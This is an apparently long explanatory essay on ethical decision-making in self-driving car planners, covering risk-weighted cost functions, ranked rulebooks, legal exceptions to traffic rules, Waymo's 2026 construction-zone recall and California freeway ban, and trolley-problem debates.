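Age is harder to account for. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, name three main influences on a pedestrian's injury and survival: the pedestrian's age, the vehicle's size or type, and the impact speed. They hold age constant to simplify the ethics, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave it out to comply with legal and ethical rules against weighing personal traits. But predicting that a frail person will be hurt more badly is different from deciding that their life counts for less, and a model of the average person understates the harm to anyone who is easier to injure. An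 age-aware model would correct this, but it would also direct the car towards whoever was most likely to survive, which amounts to choosing victims by age. Using the average is probably better, provided the planner leaves some margin for people whose injuries it underestimates.

### The limit on acceptable risk

The planner's four validity levels, from worst to best, are physically impossible, involving a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.

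For the car itself, the planner combines the risks from different road users before it checks the limit. If the car has a risk of 0.02 from a lorry and 0.03 from a van, the combined risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.03) = 0.0494

For valid trajectories, the total cost is the sum of risk, comfort and mobility (progress towards the destination). If no trajectory is valid because the car can no longer stay within the limit, the total cost includes only risk.

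Geisslinger and colleagues do not set a value for the limit. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) makes a first attempt to find one by comparing self-driving cars with other forms of transport. It also reports that a lower limit can reduce risk, based on 2,000 simulated scenarios. But if the limit is too low, ordinary driving will exceed it, because no car can move through traffic at zero risk.

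A limit on each trajectory doesn't cap the risk of a whole trip either. Suppose the limit is one in a million per two-second plan. An hour contains 1,800 such periods, so a car that stayed at the limit for an hour would build up a risk of about 0.0018. On this harm scale, that is one serious injury every 560 hours or so. A regulator who wanted to use the limit would also need to control how often cars come close to it.

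### The terms of the risk cost

Once the planner has a set of valid trajectories, it calculates a risk cost for each one from four terms. For n people with risks R₁ to Rₙ, these are:

- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- **Equality:** J_E = the average difference in risk across all pairs of people
- **Worst harm:** J_M = (highest harm to anyone)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- **Responsibility:** J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where each r is a score from 0 up to, but not including, 1 for how far that person is responsible for the danger

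The planner adds the first three, each multiplied by a weight, and subtracts the fourth:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The total-risk term is utilitarian, so it allows a high risk to one person if that lowers the risk to others enough. The equality term penalises such uneven distributions of risk. The worst-harm term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to whoever would be worst off.

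Any of these terms would lead to bad choices if used alone. Geisslinger gives an example in which a planner using only the equality term chooses certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option harms both people equally.

Combining the terms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose three people have risks of 0.040, 0 and 0.004, and another trajectory raises the zero to 0.003 while leaving the rest unchanged. This is worse for one person and better for nobody. The total-risk term rises by 0.001, but the equality term falls by 0.002 because the safest person's risk is now closer to everyone else's. With equal weights, the planner chooses the worse trajectory. This can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the total-risk weight, so anybody setting the weights should keep it below half.

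### Braking or swerving

We can now complete the invented case by adding small risks to the car's occupant. We assume that both trajectories are at the same validity level and score equally on comfort and mobility, that nobody is at fault, and that γ is 1.

| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to child | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Risk to cyclist | 0 | 0.025 |
| Risk to occupant | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Total-risk term | 0.0147 | **0.0103** |
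| Equality term | 0.0267 | **0.0160** |
| Worst-harm term | **0.10** | 0.50 |

Swerving is better on total risk and equality, while braking is better on worst harm. If the first two weights are both 1, swerving is ahead by 0.0043 + 0.0107 = 0.0150. Braking is ahead by 0.40 on worst harm, multiplied by its weight. The two trajectories cost the same when:

w_M = 0.0150 / 0.40 = 0.0375

Above that weight, the car brakes, and the child will probably have a minor injury or none. Below it, the car swerves and puts the cyclist at a small risk of a much worse collision.

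The threshold is so low because the terms have different scales. Risk is harm multiplied by a probability, which is usually small, while the worst-harm term omits the probability. With all the weights set to 1, the worst-harm term dominates, and braking has the lower cost by a wide margin.

The exponent γ is meant to correct this. Geisslinger describes it as a discount factor, found by experiment, that brings the worst-harm term into a similar range to the others. Raising 0.50 to the power of 6 gives about 0.016, and to the power of 7 about 0.008. With equal weights, the car brakes if γ is 6 and swerves if γ is 7, so the choice of γ can determine who gets hit. The exponent also shrinks moderate harms much more than severe ones, so a high γ makes the planner treat harms of 0.1 and 0.5 as nearly equal.

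Small errors in the estimated probabilities can also reverse the choice. Suppose the planner leaves out worst harm and weights the other two terms equally. It swerves when the estimated chance of hitting the cyclist is 5% and the estimated chance of hitting the child by braking is 40%. Raising the first estimate above 8%, or lowering the second below 25%, would make it brake. A prediction network trained on few examples of children running into the road could easily be wrong by that much.

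The worst-harm term is less sensitive to such errors because it doesn't use the probability. But a bell curve never quite reaches zero, so in principle almost every trajectory on a busy street has some tiny chance of a terrible collision. Unless the software ignores collisions below some minimum probability, which someone also has to set, the worst-harm term will be high for all of them and won't help the planner choose.

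When a choice depends on such fine differences, the planner shouldn't treat the winning score as a clear answer. It could repeat the calculation with slightly higher and lower probabilities to check whether the same trajectory still wins. If a different trajectory wins, braking has the advantage of lowering the speed of any collision, including one the planner failed to predict.

### The test in 2,000 scenarios

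Geisslinger and colleagues tested three versions of their planner. The ethical version weighted its distribution principles equally, a selfish version minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard version ignored risk. The 2,000 scenarios came from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems set in cities, on country roads and on highways. Some used recorded traffic, and researchers built others by hand to be dangerous.

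The researchers compared the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users. Both risk-aware versions produced lower values than the standard one for every group, including people outside the car. Even the selfish version can be expected to protect others, since avoiding a collision spares both parties. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical one left the car's own risk about the same and clearly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers show these differences in charts but do not give them as percentages.

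They also added up the harm from crashes that actually happened in the simulation, and found that the ethical and selfish versions caused similar harm to other road users. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

The crash result deserves more attention than the risk values, because a planner designed to minimise an estimate of risk should do well when graded on that same estimate. The crashes are a more independent check, although the same model still calculates the harm, and they support the ethical version less strongly than the risk values do.

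The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Geisslinger points out that another vehicle might slowly drive into the back of the car, which a real driver would normally avoid. In a 2023 competition that used CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in the next. The crash counts are therefore weak evidence of how often the car would crash on ordinary streets. Because the traffic couldn't react, the researchers left out the responsibility term, so the test provides no evidence about how that term works.

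The public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, includes settings for all three versions, so other researchers can check the results. According to the repository, running every scenario takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. As of 2023, the Technical University of Munich had validated the algorithm only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

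### Other ways to build harm into a planner

Pickering and Burnham consider a later moment, when a collision is already certain. A car carrying two people is about 10 metres from a rigid barrier and can either hit it or steer into two pedestrians. The car brakes in both cases, but from 20 m/s (45 mph), with braking limited to 5 m/s², it still hits the barrier or the pedestrians at about 17 m/s.

Pickering and Burnham's system assesses the risk to the people in the car by estimating how far the front of the car will crumple, and the risk to pedestrians by the impact speed. It treats crumpling of up to 0.59 metres as low risk because the passenger compartment stays intact. It converts both measures to a cost on a common scale using fuzzy logic, which allows a value to be partly "low" and partly "high". The car steers towards the option with the lower total cost. Pickering and Burnham vary the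 starting speed, the number of occupants and the number of pedestrians to see how each affects the choice.

This describes the occupants' protection in more detail than a general injury curve does. But the system treats both collisions as certain, so it can't compare a likely minor crash with an unlikely severe one, and it has no term for fairness. The common scale also contains an ethical judgement about how much crumpling is as bad as a given impact with a pedestrian.

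Waiting until a collision is certain also misses the best opportunity to reduce harm. With the same 10 metres and the same braking, a car travelling at 12 m/s (27 mph) would hit the target at about 6.6 m/s instead of 17 m/s. A planner that counts risk continuously can favour slowing down before the crash becomes unavoidable.

More recent work applies similar ideas in different kinds of planner. In 2026 simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, balancing the risks of all road users raised the car's own risk and lowered everyone else's. Geisslinger and colleagues found that the car's own risk stayed about the same. Both sets of results suggest that people outside the car benefit, but it is unclear how much the risk to occupants rises, if at all. The two teams used different scenarios, so their results can't be used to tell which planner is better.

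*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same kind of cost to train a driving system. The ethical mode counts the risk to all road users and penalises both large differences in risk between them and the most severe possible harm, however unlikely. It gives all road users equal weight, but designers could give more to pedestrians and cyclists. The selfish mode counts only the risk to the car.

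Using the cost function to train a network makes the ethical choice harder to inspect. In a planner that scores trajectories one by one, an engineer can raise the worst-harm weight and see at once whether the car would still swerve. A trained network's parameters were fitted to the old weights, so the engineer has to retrain it and then test whether its driving reflects the new ones.

### Who sets the weights

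Geisslinger and colleagues say that the weights should come from a social consensus, and suggest that different countries or even individuals might want different ones. Letting each owner choose is the weakest of these options. The researchers note that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs. Many owners would therefore probably choose the selfish setting that the algorithm was meant to prevent, and the cyclist would bear the extra risk without having a say.

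Geisslinger tried to find the weights with a survey. Each of nine questions described two people and two options, with a probability and a level of harm for each person. Participants chose the option they thought fairer, without knowing which person they might be. Software then calculated which combination of weights best explained each participant's answers.

After removing people who had clicked through too quickly, Geisslinger had 247 participants. Their average weights were:

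| Term | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Total risk | 53.5% |
| Worst harm | 34.7% |
| Equality | 11.7% |

For about 81% of participants, a combination of these weights fitted to that person could reproduce all nine answers. Random answers could be reproduced this way only about 7% of the time. This is good evidence that the three terms capture how people answered these particular questions. However, Geisslinger wrote the questions so that every option matched at least one of the terms, so the survey was unlikely to reveal a principle he had left out.

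It is also weak evidence of what the public wants, because most participants were men in their twenties and Germans were heavily overrepresented. Participants disagreed widely, with individual weights for worst harm ranging across about 85 percentage points. A car that used the average could make choices that few of them would have made.

Another difficulty is that the survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80% so that people could picture them, while those in ordinary traffic are usually tiny. Smaller probabilities make worst harm far more dominant at the same weight. With the survey's average weights and no exponent, braking beats swerving by a wide margin for the invented car. With the same weights, the car still brakes at γ = 6 but swerves at γ = 7. The participants were never asked about γ, so the survey alone can't settle what the car should do.

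According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the ethicists Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save, whether it wants to or not. Asking the public for numerical weights may be a poor way to do this, because hardly anyone can say what a worst-harm weight of 0.0375 would mean in practice. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes related criticisms that it is unclear how designers of such planners select the principles, how the planners resolve conflicts between them, and whether the resulting decisions fit legal and social expectations. The paper proposes that a car's behaviour should reflect the reasons of the people involved, and that somebody should remain responsible for it.

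People could judge a planner's choices in example scenes more easily than they could judge its weights. A developer could publish a few hundred scenes, including versions of the child and the cyclist, and show which trajectory the planner chooses in each. It could also report how far each weight, probability and exponent would have to change to alter that choice. A regulator could then object to a specific decision without understanding the whole formula, and the developer would have to explain how it changed the weights in response.

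### Whether fault should reduce protection

The responsibility term is the most contentious part of the algorithm, because it makes the planner give less weight to the safety of people who have put themselves in danger. Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility in three ways:

- A road user who breaks a traffic rule and so causes a risk is responsible for it. The software works out every place a person could legally reach, and a collision outside that area counts against them.
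- Drivers always carry a small share, because their vehicles are heavy and fast.
- A driver who had more ways to avoid the collision carries more, as when one car runs into the back of another.

The researchers do not say how large the scores should be for particular violations. They argue that the term is fair and encourages responsible behaviour. For example, it might discourage pedestrians who know that self-driving cars will stop from stepping out in front of them.

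Subtracting part of a person's risk can cancel the total risk if the formula has a wrong term. One preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues prints the last term of the risk cost as w_B J_B instead of w_B J_R, which would have this effect if taken literally. The surrounding text makes clear that this is a misprint, and their July 2022 version prints J_R.

A more serious flaw in both preprints is that they divide total risk by the number of people but not the responsibility term. With three people, the total-risk part of the score therefore multiplies the child's risk by ⅓ − r, where r is her responsibility score. If r is above ⅓, this multiplier is negative, and the planner can improve that part of the score by putting her in more danger. The other terms might outweigh this, but a safe formula shouldn't depend on them to do so.

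In the thesis, Geisslinger recognises that a car might deliberately raise the risk to a responsible person. To prevent this, Geisslinger divides the responsibility term by the number of people as well, which gives the version of the formula used here. The child's risk is then multiplied by (1 − r)/3, which is always positive because r is less than 1.

The corrected formula still lowers her protection. Suppose the child has broken a traffic rule by running into the road, her score is 0.5, and the planner uses only the total-risk term. Her risk counts for half:

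- Braking: 0.020 + 0 + 0.004 = 0.0240
- Swerving: 0.0025 + 0.025 + 0.001 = 0.0285

(Both totals leave out the division by three, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Before the reduction, the planner swerved to protect her. Now it brakes, because the reduction gives her safety less weight. The switch happens when her score passes about 0.37.

A reasonable argument for this result is that the cyclist did nothing wrong, and swerving would expose him to a danger that somebody else created. But the planner can protect him in either of two ways while still counting the child's injuries in full, regardless of fault. The worst-harm term already favours braking, and a designer could also add a penalty for directing danger towards someone who was not already at risk.

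The reduction also affects situations with no innocent third party. The total cost includes mobility, so when the planner counts a person's risk at half its value, it will accept up to twice as much risk to that person for the same time saved. Even if a pedestrian is wrong to cross against a red light, that is a poor reason for the car to slow down less.

The case against the responsibility term is clearest when the pedestrian is a child. She may not understand the rule, so blaming her is unfair. The term can't deter her either, and it would deter an adult only if they knew about it and believed that the car might hit them. In Santa Monica, police said that the nine-year-old had crossed the street outside her school without using a crosswalk. A planner that assigned responsibility by location could have counted her as at fault and given less weight to her safety.

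The software would often misjudge who was responsible, too. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that it can't easily tell a careless pedestrian from somebody running for their life. It could make the same mistake with the woman in San Francisco, whom another car had thrown into the Cruise car's path. A pedestrian could not lawfully have walked there, so a test based on her position alone might classify her as responsible.

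Designers could exempt children, but the ADS would then have to recognise a child in the fraction of a second after she appeared, perhaps half hidden behind a car. If it mistook her for a short adult, it would protect her less. It would be safer to set the responsibility score to zero for everyone on foot or on a bicycle. Drivers would still bear some responsibility for the danger their vehicles create, which fits the researchers' point that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. The planner can still use traffic rules to predict where people are likely to go, and a court can decide afterwards who was at fault.

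## Ranking rules when traffic law, safety and progress conflict

A planner that adds every consideration into one weighted total can trade any of them for any other. A long enough delay will outweigh a little extra danger to a cyclist, and giving danger more weight only increases the delay needed to outweigh it. A planner can instead rank the rules, comparing trajectories on the most important rule first and using a lower rule only to choose among trajectories that are equal on every rule above it.

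### How a rulebook works

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues formally defined this idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and used rulebooks to specify how the company's cars should behave.

Each rule r assigns every possible outcome x a violation score r(x). The score is zero if the outcome complies with the rule, and worse violations score higher. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

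The scores matter because the car may have to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule scored 1 for any speeding, a car that had to exceed the limit for a moment would not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. They forbid no outcome outright, so the planner can always find the least bad one.

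A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y when:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. If the rules form a single list from most to least important, the planner ranks outcomes in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

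### A van, a cyclist and a solid line

In an invented case, a van has stopped at the edge of a two-lane road with a solid centre line. A cyclist has stopped alongside to talk to the driver. The oncoming lane is empty, and the car behind has three options:

| | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from 1.5 m of clearance | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |
| Distance over the line | 0 | 0 | 0.7 m |
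| Blocked by the van | Yes | No | No |

The same three rules can produce any of the three choices:

| Order of rules, highest first | Choice |
|---|---|
| Clearance, line, blockage | Wait |
| Clearance, blockage, line | Cross the line |
| Line, blockage, clearance | Squeeze past |

With the top order, the clearance rule forbids squeezing past and the line rule forbids crossing the line. The planner never reaches the blockage rule, so the car would wait indefinitely.

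Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the planner of a research car that had to pass a stationary vehicle. When they ranked clearance above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When they reversed the two, the path stayed in the lane but passed closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed. They ranked the blockage rule highest both times, so the planner could never choose to wait. Ruling out waiting is acceptable when the obstacle is an empty vehicle, but not when somebody is standing next to it.

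Now suppose a planner instead chooses the option with the lowest weighted sum of penalties, with 10 points per metre of missing clearance, 5 per metre over the line and 0.05 per second of delay. Crossing the line adds 3.5 points and squeezing past adds 7. Waiting reaches 3.5 points after 70 seconds, so the car waits if it predicts that the van will leave within that time, and otherwise crosses the line. This is roughly what a sensible driver would do, but none of the three strict orders produces this behaviour. To get it from a strict order, a designer would have to write the 70-second limit into the blockage rule.

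The weighted sum can lead to the wrong choice when traffic fills the oncoming lane and the car can't cross into it. If the car expects to wait more than 140 seconds, it squeezes past the cyclist. Doubling the weight on clearance would only raise that threshold to 280 seconds. A planner that puts clearance at the top of a strict order would never squeeze past to avoid a wait.

A strict order has the opposite weakness, because a trivial difference on a high rule outweighs everything below it. If crossing would leave the cyclist 1.49 metres instead of 1.5, waiting wins on clearance by a centimetre and the car stays behind the van. The car's estimate of the cyclist's position will also shift by a few centimetres from one cycle to the next, so it could keep switching between crossing and waiting. One fix is to treat differences under 5 cm as ties, but this makes the ranking inconsistent. A shortfall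 of 0 ties with 4 cm, and 4 cm ties with 8 cm, yet 0 beats 8 cm. Rounding every shortfall into fixed bands removes the inconsistency but leaves a sudden jump at the edge of each band.

If the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, two trajectories will almost never have exactly the same score, so the lower rules, which only break ties, will hardly ever be used. To avoid this, a designer can set the planner to ignore risks below some minimum. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies that work to vehicle control.

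A mixture of ranking and weighting works best for the van. Rules in a rulebook can share a rank, and the designer may then combine them into a weighted sum. If clearance stands alone at the top, and the penalties for crossing the line and for delay are added together below it, the car waits up to 70 seconds, then crosses the line if the way is clear, and never squeezes past the van. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* points out that a pure weighted sum is the case where all the rules have equal rank. The designer has to decide which rules can be traded against each other. Geisslinger's planner already has this mixed structure, since it sorts trajectories into validity levels before adding up their penalties.

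### Who sets the order

A rulebook can leave some priorities open. If it doesn't rank staying behind the lane line against keeping clearance, then neither crossing the line nor squeezing past is better, and the manufacturer may choose. A regulator could therefore publish only the priorities it cares about. Manufacturers could add further priorities, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules below the existing ones. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference in the original rulebook.

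Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore fully would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They wanted national or global regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

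One of their experiments shows why engineers shouldn't settle these rankings alone. In the planner's model of the scene, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it would hit at a higher speed. A company that pays for at-fault collisions has a financial reason to prefer that second ranking.

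Asking the public to rank the rules has problems too. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, arranges rules in groups so that users can reorder whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they might rank progress above the rules of the road. An algorithm can also swap priorities until the rulebook agrees as well as possible with trajectories that people have marked as better. But people who routinely speed may well prefer trajectories that break the speed limit, and the algorithm could not distinguish that habit from a justified exception to the rule.

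### When the car may break a traffic rule

Chris Gerdes, an engineering professor at Stanford, encountered this conflict in an early test with a driverless dune buggy. Cones and sawhorses represented a road crew, and the car had to cross a double yellow line to get past them. According to Gulf News' *Erecting the ethics barrier for autonomous driving*, the car compromised between obeying the line and going around the cones, veering at the last moment and nearly hitting them. It would have been safer to stop behind the cones or to cross the line early.

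Gerdes later worked with engineers at Ford on a legal answer. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the duty of care, which American law places on every driver. They rank this duty first, avoiding harm second and obeying the traffic code third. The car may set aside a traffic rule only if all of these conditions hold:

- Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision.
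- The car can't avoid the collision while obeying the rule.
- Obeying would lead to greater harm.
- Breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to another road user.

The conditions follow the legal defence of necessity, under which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues there was no reasonable alternative. Courts have also interpreted some traffic rules flexibly. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Texas ruling that a driver may, when prudent, leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

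The planner tracks two distances around the car. The larger is the minimum gap that satisfies the duty of care, and the smaller marks a collision. If someone comes inside the larger gap, the car has reason to brake or move away within the law. It may consider breaking a traffic rule only if it predicts a collision, and the planned trajectory must end with the car obeying the rules again or in a safe state. For example, if a pedestrian steps out and the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting her.

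The stopped van fails this test, because nobody is about to be hit. Whether the car may pass depends on how the local law is worded. If the code allows drivers to cross the line to get round an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let the ADS treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and cross when it is reasonably safe. If the code has no such exception, the car has to wait, and the developer should ask the regulator to change the rule. The car may not cross just because most human drivers would. Gerdes says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that there is no legal basis for letting a car speed because people do.

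This is a good default because every compliant car slows down when a legislature lowers a speed limit, and people can argue in public about a rule that turns out to be foolish. The drawback is that cars will sometimes block a road where a person would have used common sense, and D'Amato and colleagues accept that mobility may suffer.

D'Amato and colleagues' claim that developers need no new laws is harder to accept. Courts judge necessity after a single emergency, whereas a developer decides in advance for thousands of cars. The planner also needs an exact distance for "reasonable care", which the law rarely specifies. D'Amato and colleagues note that few traffic cases reach an appeals court and that each ruling binds only one state. They also count every collision as harm without estimating its severity. That estimate is difficult, but without it the planner treats a scraped mirror and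 a broken leg as equally harmful.

Several authorities can permit a car to break a traffic rule. Lawmakers and regulators can write standing exceptions, and a court can excuse a violation afterwards. A developer can program the emergency exception because the law already recognises it, but shouldn't create new exceptions for convenience. A remote worker can help the car interpret an ambiguous rule but has no more authority than the company to waive a clear one. Police and other emergency officials can override the usual rules on the spot. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and police can cite the company for its cars' violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

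### Recall 26E035: failing to see a closure and failing to respect it

Waymo's freeway recall covers 13 events in which driverless cars entered construction zones, and may involve a bad ranking of rules. NHTSA's filing describes six of these events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

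The Bay Area case, involving seven cars, came less than a month later, on 18 May. According to the filing, the cause was "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards, a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

If the car doesn't recognise the closure, the rulebook's rule against entering closed lanes gives every trajectory a score of zero, so moving that rule to the top of the order would change nothing. If the car recognises the closure but ranks another hazard above it, the rules need reordering.

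The two faults can also combine, which may be why "and/or" appears in the filing. Suppose a planner with a weighted cost function estimates a 30% chance that the lane is closed. The penalty is 10 points for entering a closed lane and 4 for staying near a hazard in the car's own lane. The expected penalty for entering is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than 4, so the car enters. It would have stayed out if the planner had estimated the chance of a closure at above 40%, or if the penalty for entering a closed lane had been above 13.3 points, so an engineer could fairly blame either fault.

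Waymo could test whether a car entered a closed lane because it failed to recognise the closure or because it gave the closure too low a priority, by replaying the drive with the lane correctly labelled. If the car still enters, its priorities are at fault. If it stays out, the fault was in recognition, though its priorities might still fail when there is a stronger incentive to enter.

The filing doesn't list the other hazards. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone in May, said there were construction signs and lights and that the car sped up (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). His account fits either fault, since the software may not recognise a sign that is obvious to a passenger.

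Under the Stanford principles, very few hazards would justify entering a lane closed by cones. A slow lorry ahead would not, because the car can brake. Even an imminent crash would justify it only if the car did not endanger anyone working behind the cones, which is seldom certain at freeway speed. An absolute ban on crossing cones would still be wrong, because police may direct traffic through the closed lane after a crash, and a car that did not follow would block the only way past.

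Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June and began updating the cars' software on 16 June to address both faults. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to give remote workers more ways to help a car that has entered one. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. The public return came later, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, still expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways on 30 July.

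### The California freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

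California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. MyNewsLA reported in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) that the restriction applies to both carrying passengers and driverless testing. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Such a finding is one of the grounds for revoking a permit altogether, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

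Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides the same day in every market that had them, which also included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said the Route 101 events did not "involve any injuries or collisions" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It said it was working with the DMV to resume service and would keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. According to Potter, it also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

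That description is hard to reconcile with the dates. The 13 events in the recall happened on only three days, and the three cars in November entered the same closure. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so several can mishandle one unusual layout before anybody intervenes. The absence of injuries is little evidence of how dangerous the events were, because it depended partly on where the workers happened to be standing.

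The recall may still have reduced the problem without ending it. One construction-zone incident is known from the months after the cars returned, compared with incidents on three days in April and May. As with the school-bus incidents, outsiders can't calculate a rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. They also don't know whether the cars in the November incident failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and went in anyway.

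The traffic break may be a different problem. The recall software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. News reports of the Interstate 280 incident don't mention roadworks, so that improvement may not have applied. The car could have detected the patrol cars correctly and treated them as slow traffic to overtake. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said such cars can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

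In late November 2026, the ban and the wider suspension were both still in force, and *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, gave no date for the return of driverless freeway rides. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can both detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo would do best to test detection and response separately. Engineers could test detection with unfamiliar arrangements of cones and signs. To test response, they could enter a lane closure into the car's system as certain, put a slow lorry in front of the car and see whether the car stays out of the closed lane. They should also have patrol cars hold back traffic on a stretch with no roadworks.

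## Deciding what the car should do when a collision is unavoidable

A cost function or a ranked rulebook always returns a trajectory, even when every available trajectory ends in a collision. The designers' choices therefore determine who gets hit, even if they never considered the case. Philosophers have debated for more than a decade whether designers should make this decision deliberately, and psychologists have asked millions of people what the car should do.

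### The trolley and the tunnel

The English philosopher Philippa Foot described the original trolley problem in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto another where one man is working, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. In many surveys, about 90% of people choose to kill the one and save the five.

In 2014, the philosopher Jason Millar described a self-driving car in a similar position. The car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Millar also asked who should make this decision. In a reader poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, 64% wanted the car to carry straight on. When asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers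 and 12% the manufacturer.

The argument that cars need a rule for such cases has four premises:

1. Some unavoidable collisions leave the car a choice between victims.
2. The car can recognise such a case in time.
3. Its choice changes who gets hurt.
4. People who make that choice in advance, with time to think, owe others a justification for it.

If all four claims are true, manufacturers need a rule they can defend. The first three claims are weaker than they seem, but most of the objections to the fourth fail.

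### How often would a car have this choice?

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) retells a plausible example from Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves in front of it. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, objects that trolley cases make conflicting assumptions, namely that a car cannot avoid a collision but can still choose whom to hit. A car moving too fast to avoid the collision probably lacks the control to choose a victim, and at speeds low enough for a meaningful choice it can usually avoid the collision.

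The braking and swerving figures used earlier support the first half of this objection. Below about 28 mph, a car that has room to swerve 2 metres sideways also has room to stop. At 30 mph, the range of distances at which it can swerve but can't stop is less than a metre long. At 45 mph the range is about 11 metres, and the dilemma arises only if the hazard appears within it. If the hazard appears further away, the car can stop, and if it appears closer, the car can neither stop nor swerve in time.

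These limits can shift. A swerve of 1 metre would lower the threshold to about 20 mph, and a car whose brakes have failed can still steer but can't stop, whatever its speed. The best-known survey on the subject assumes a sudden brake failure. The first premise is therefore true, but the events it describes are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are, partly because human drivers who die in crashes can't report whether they had a choice.

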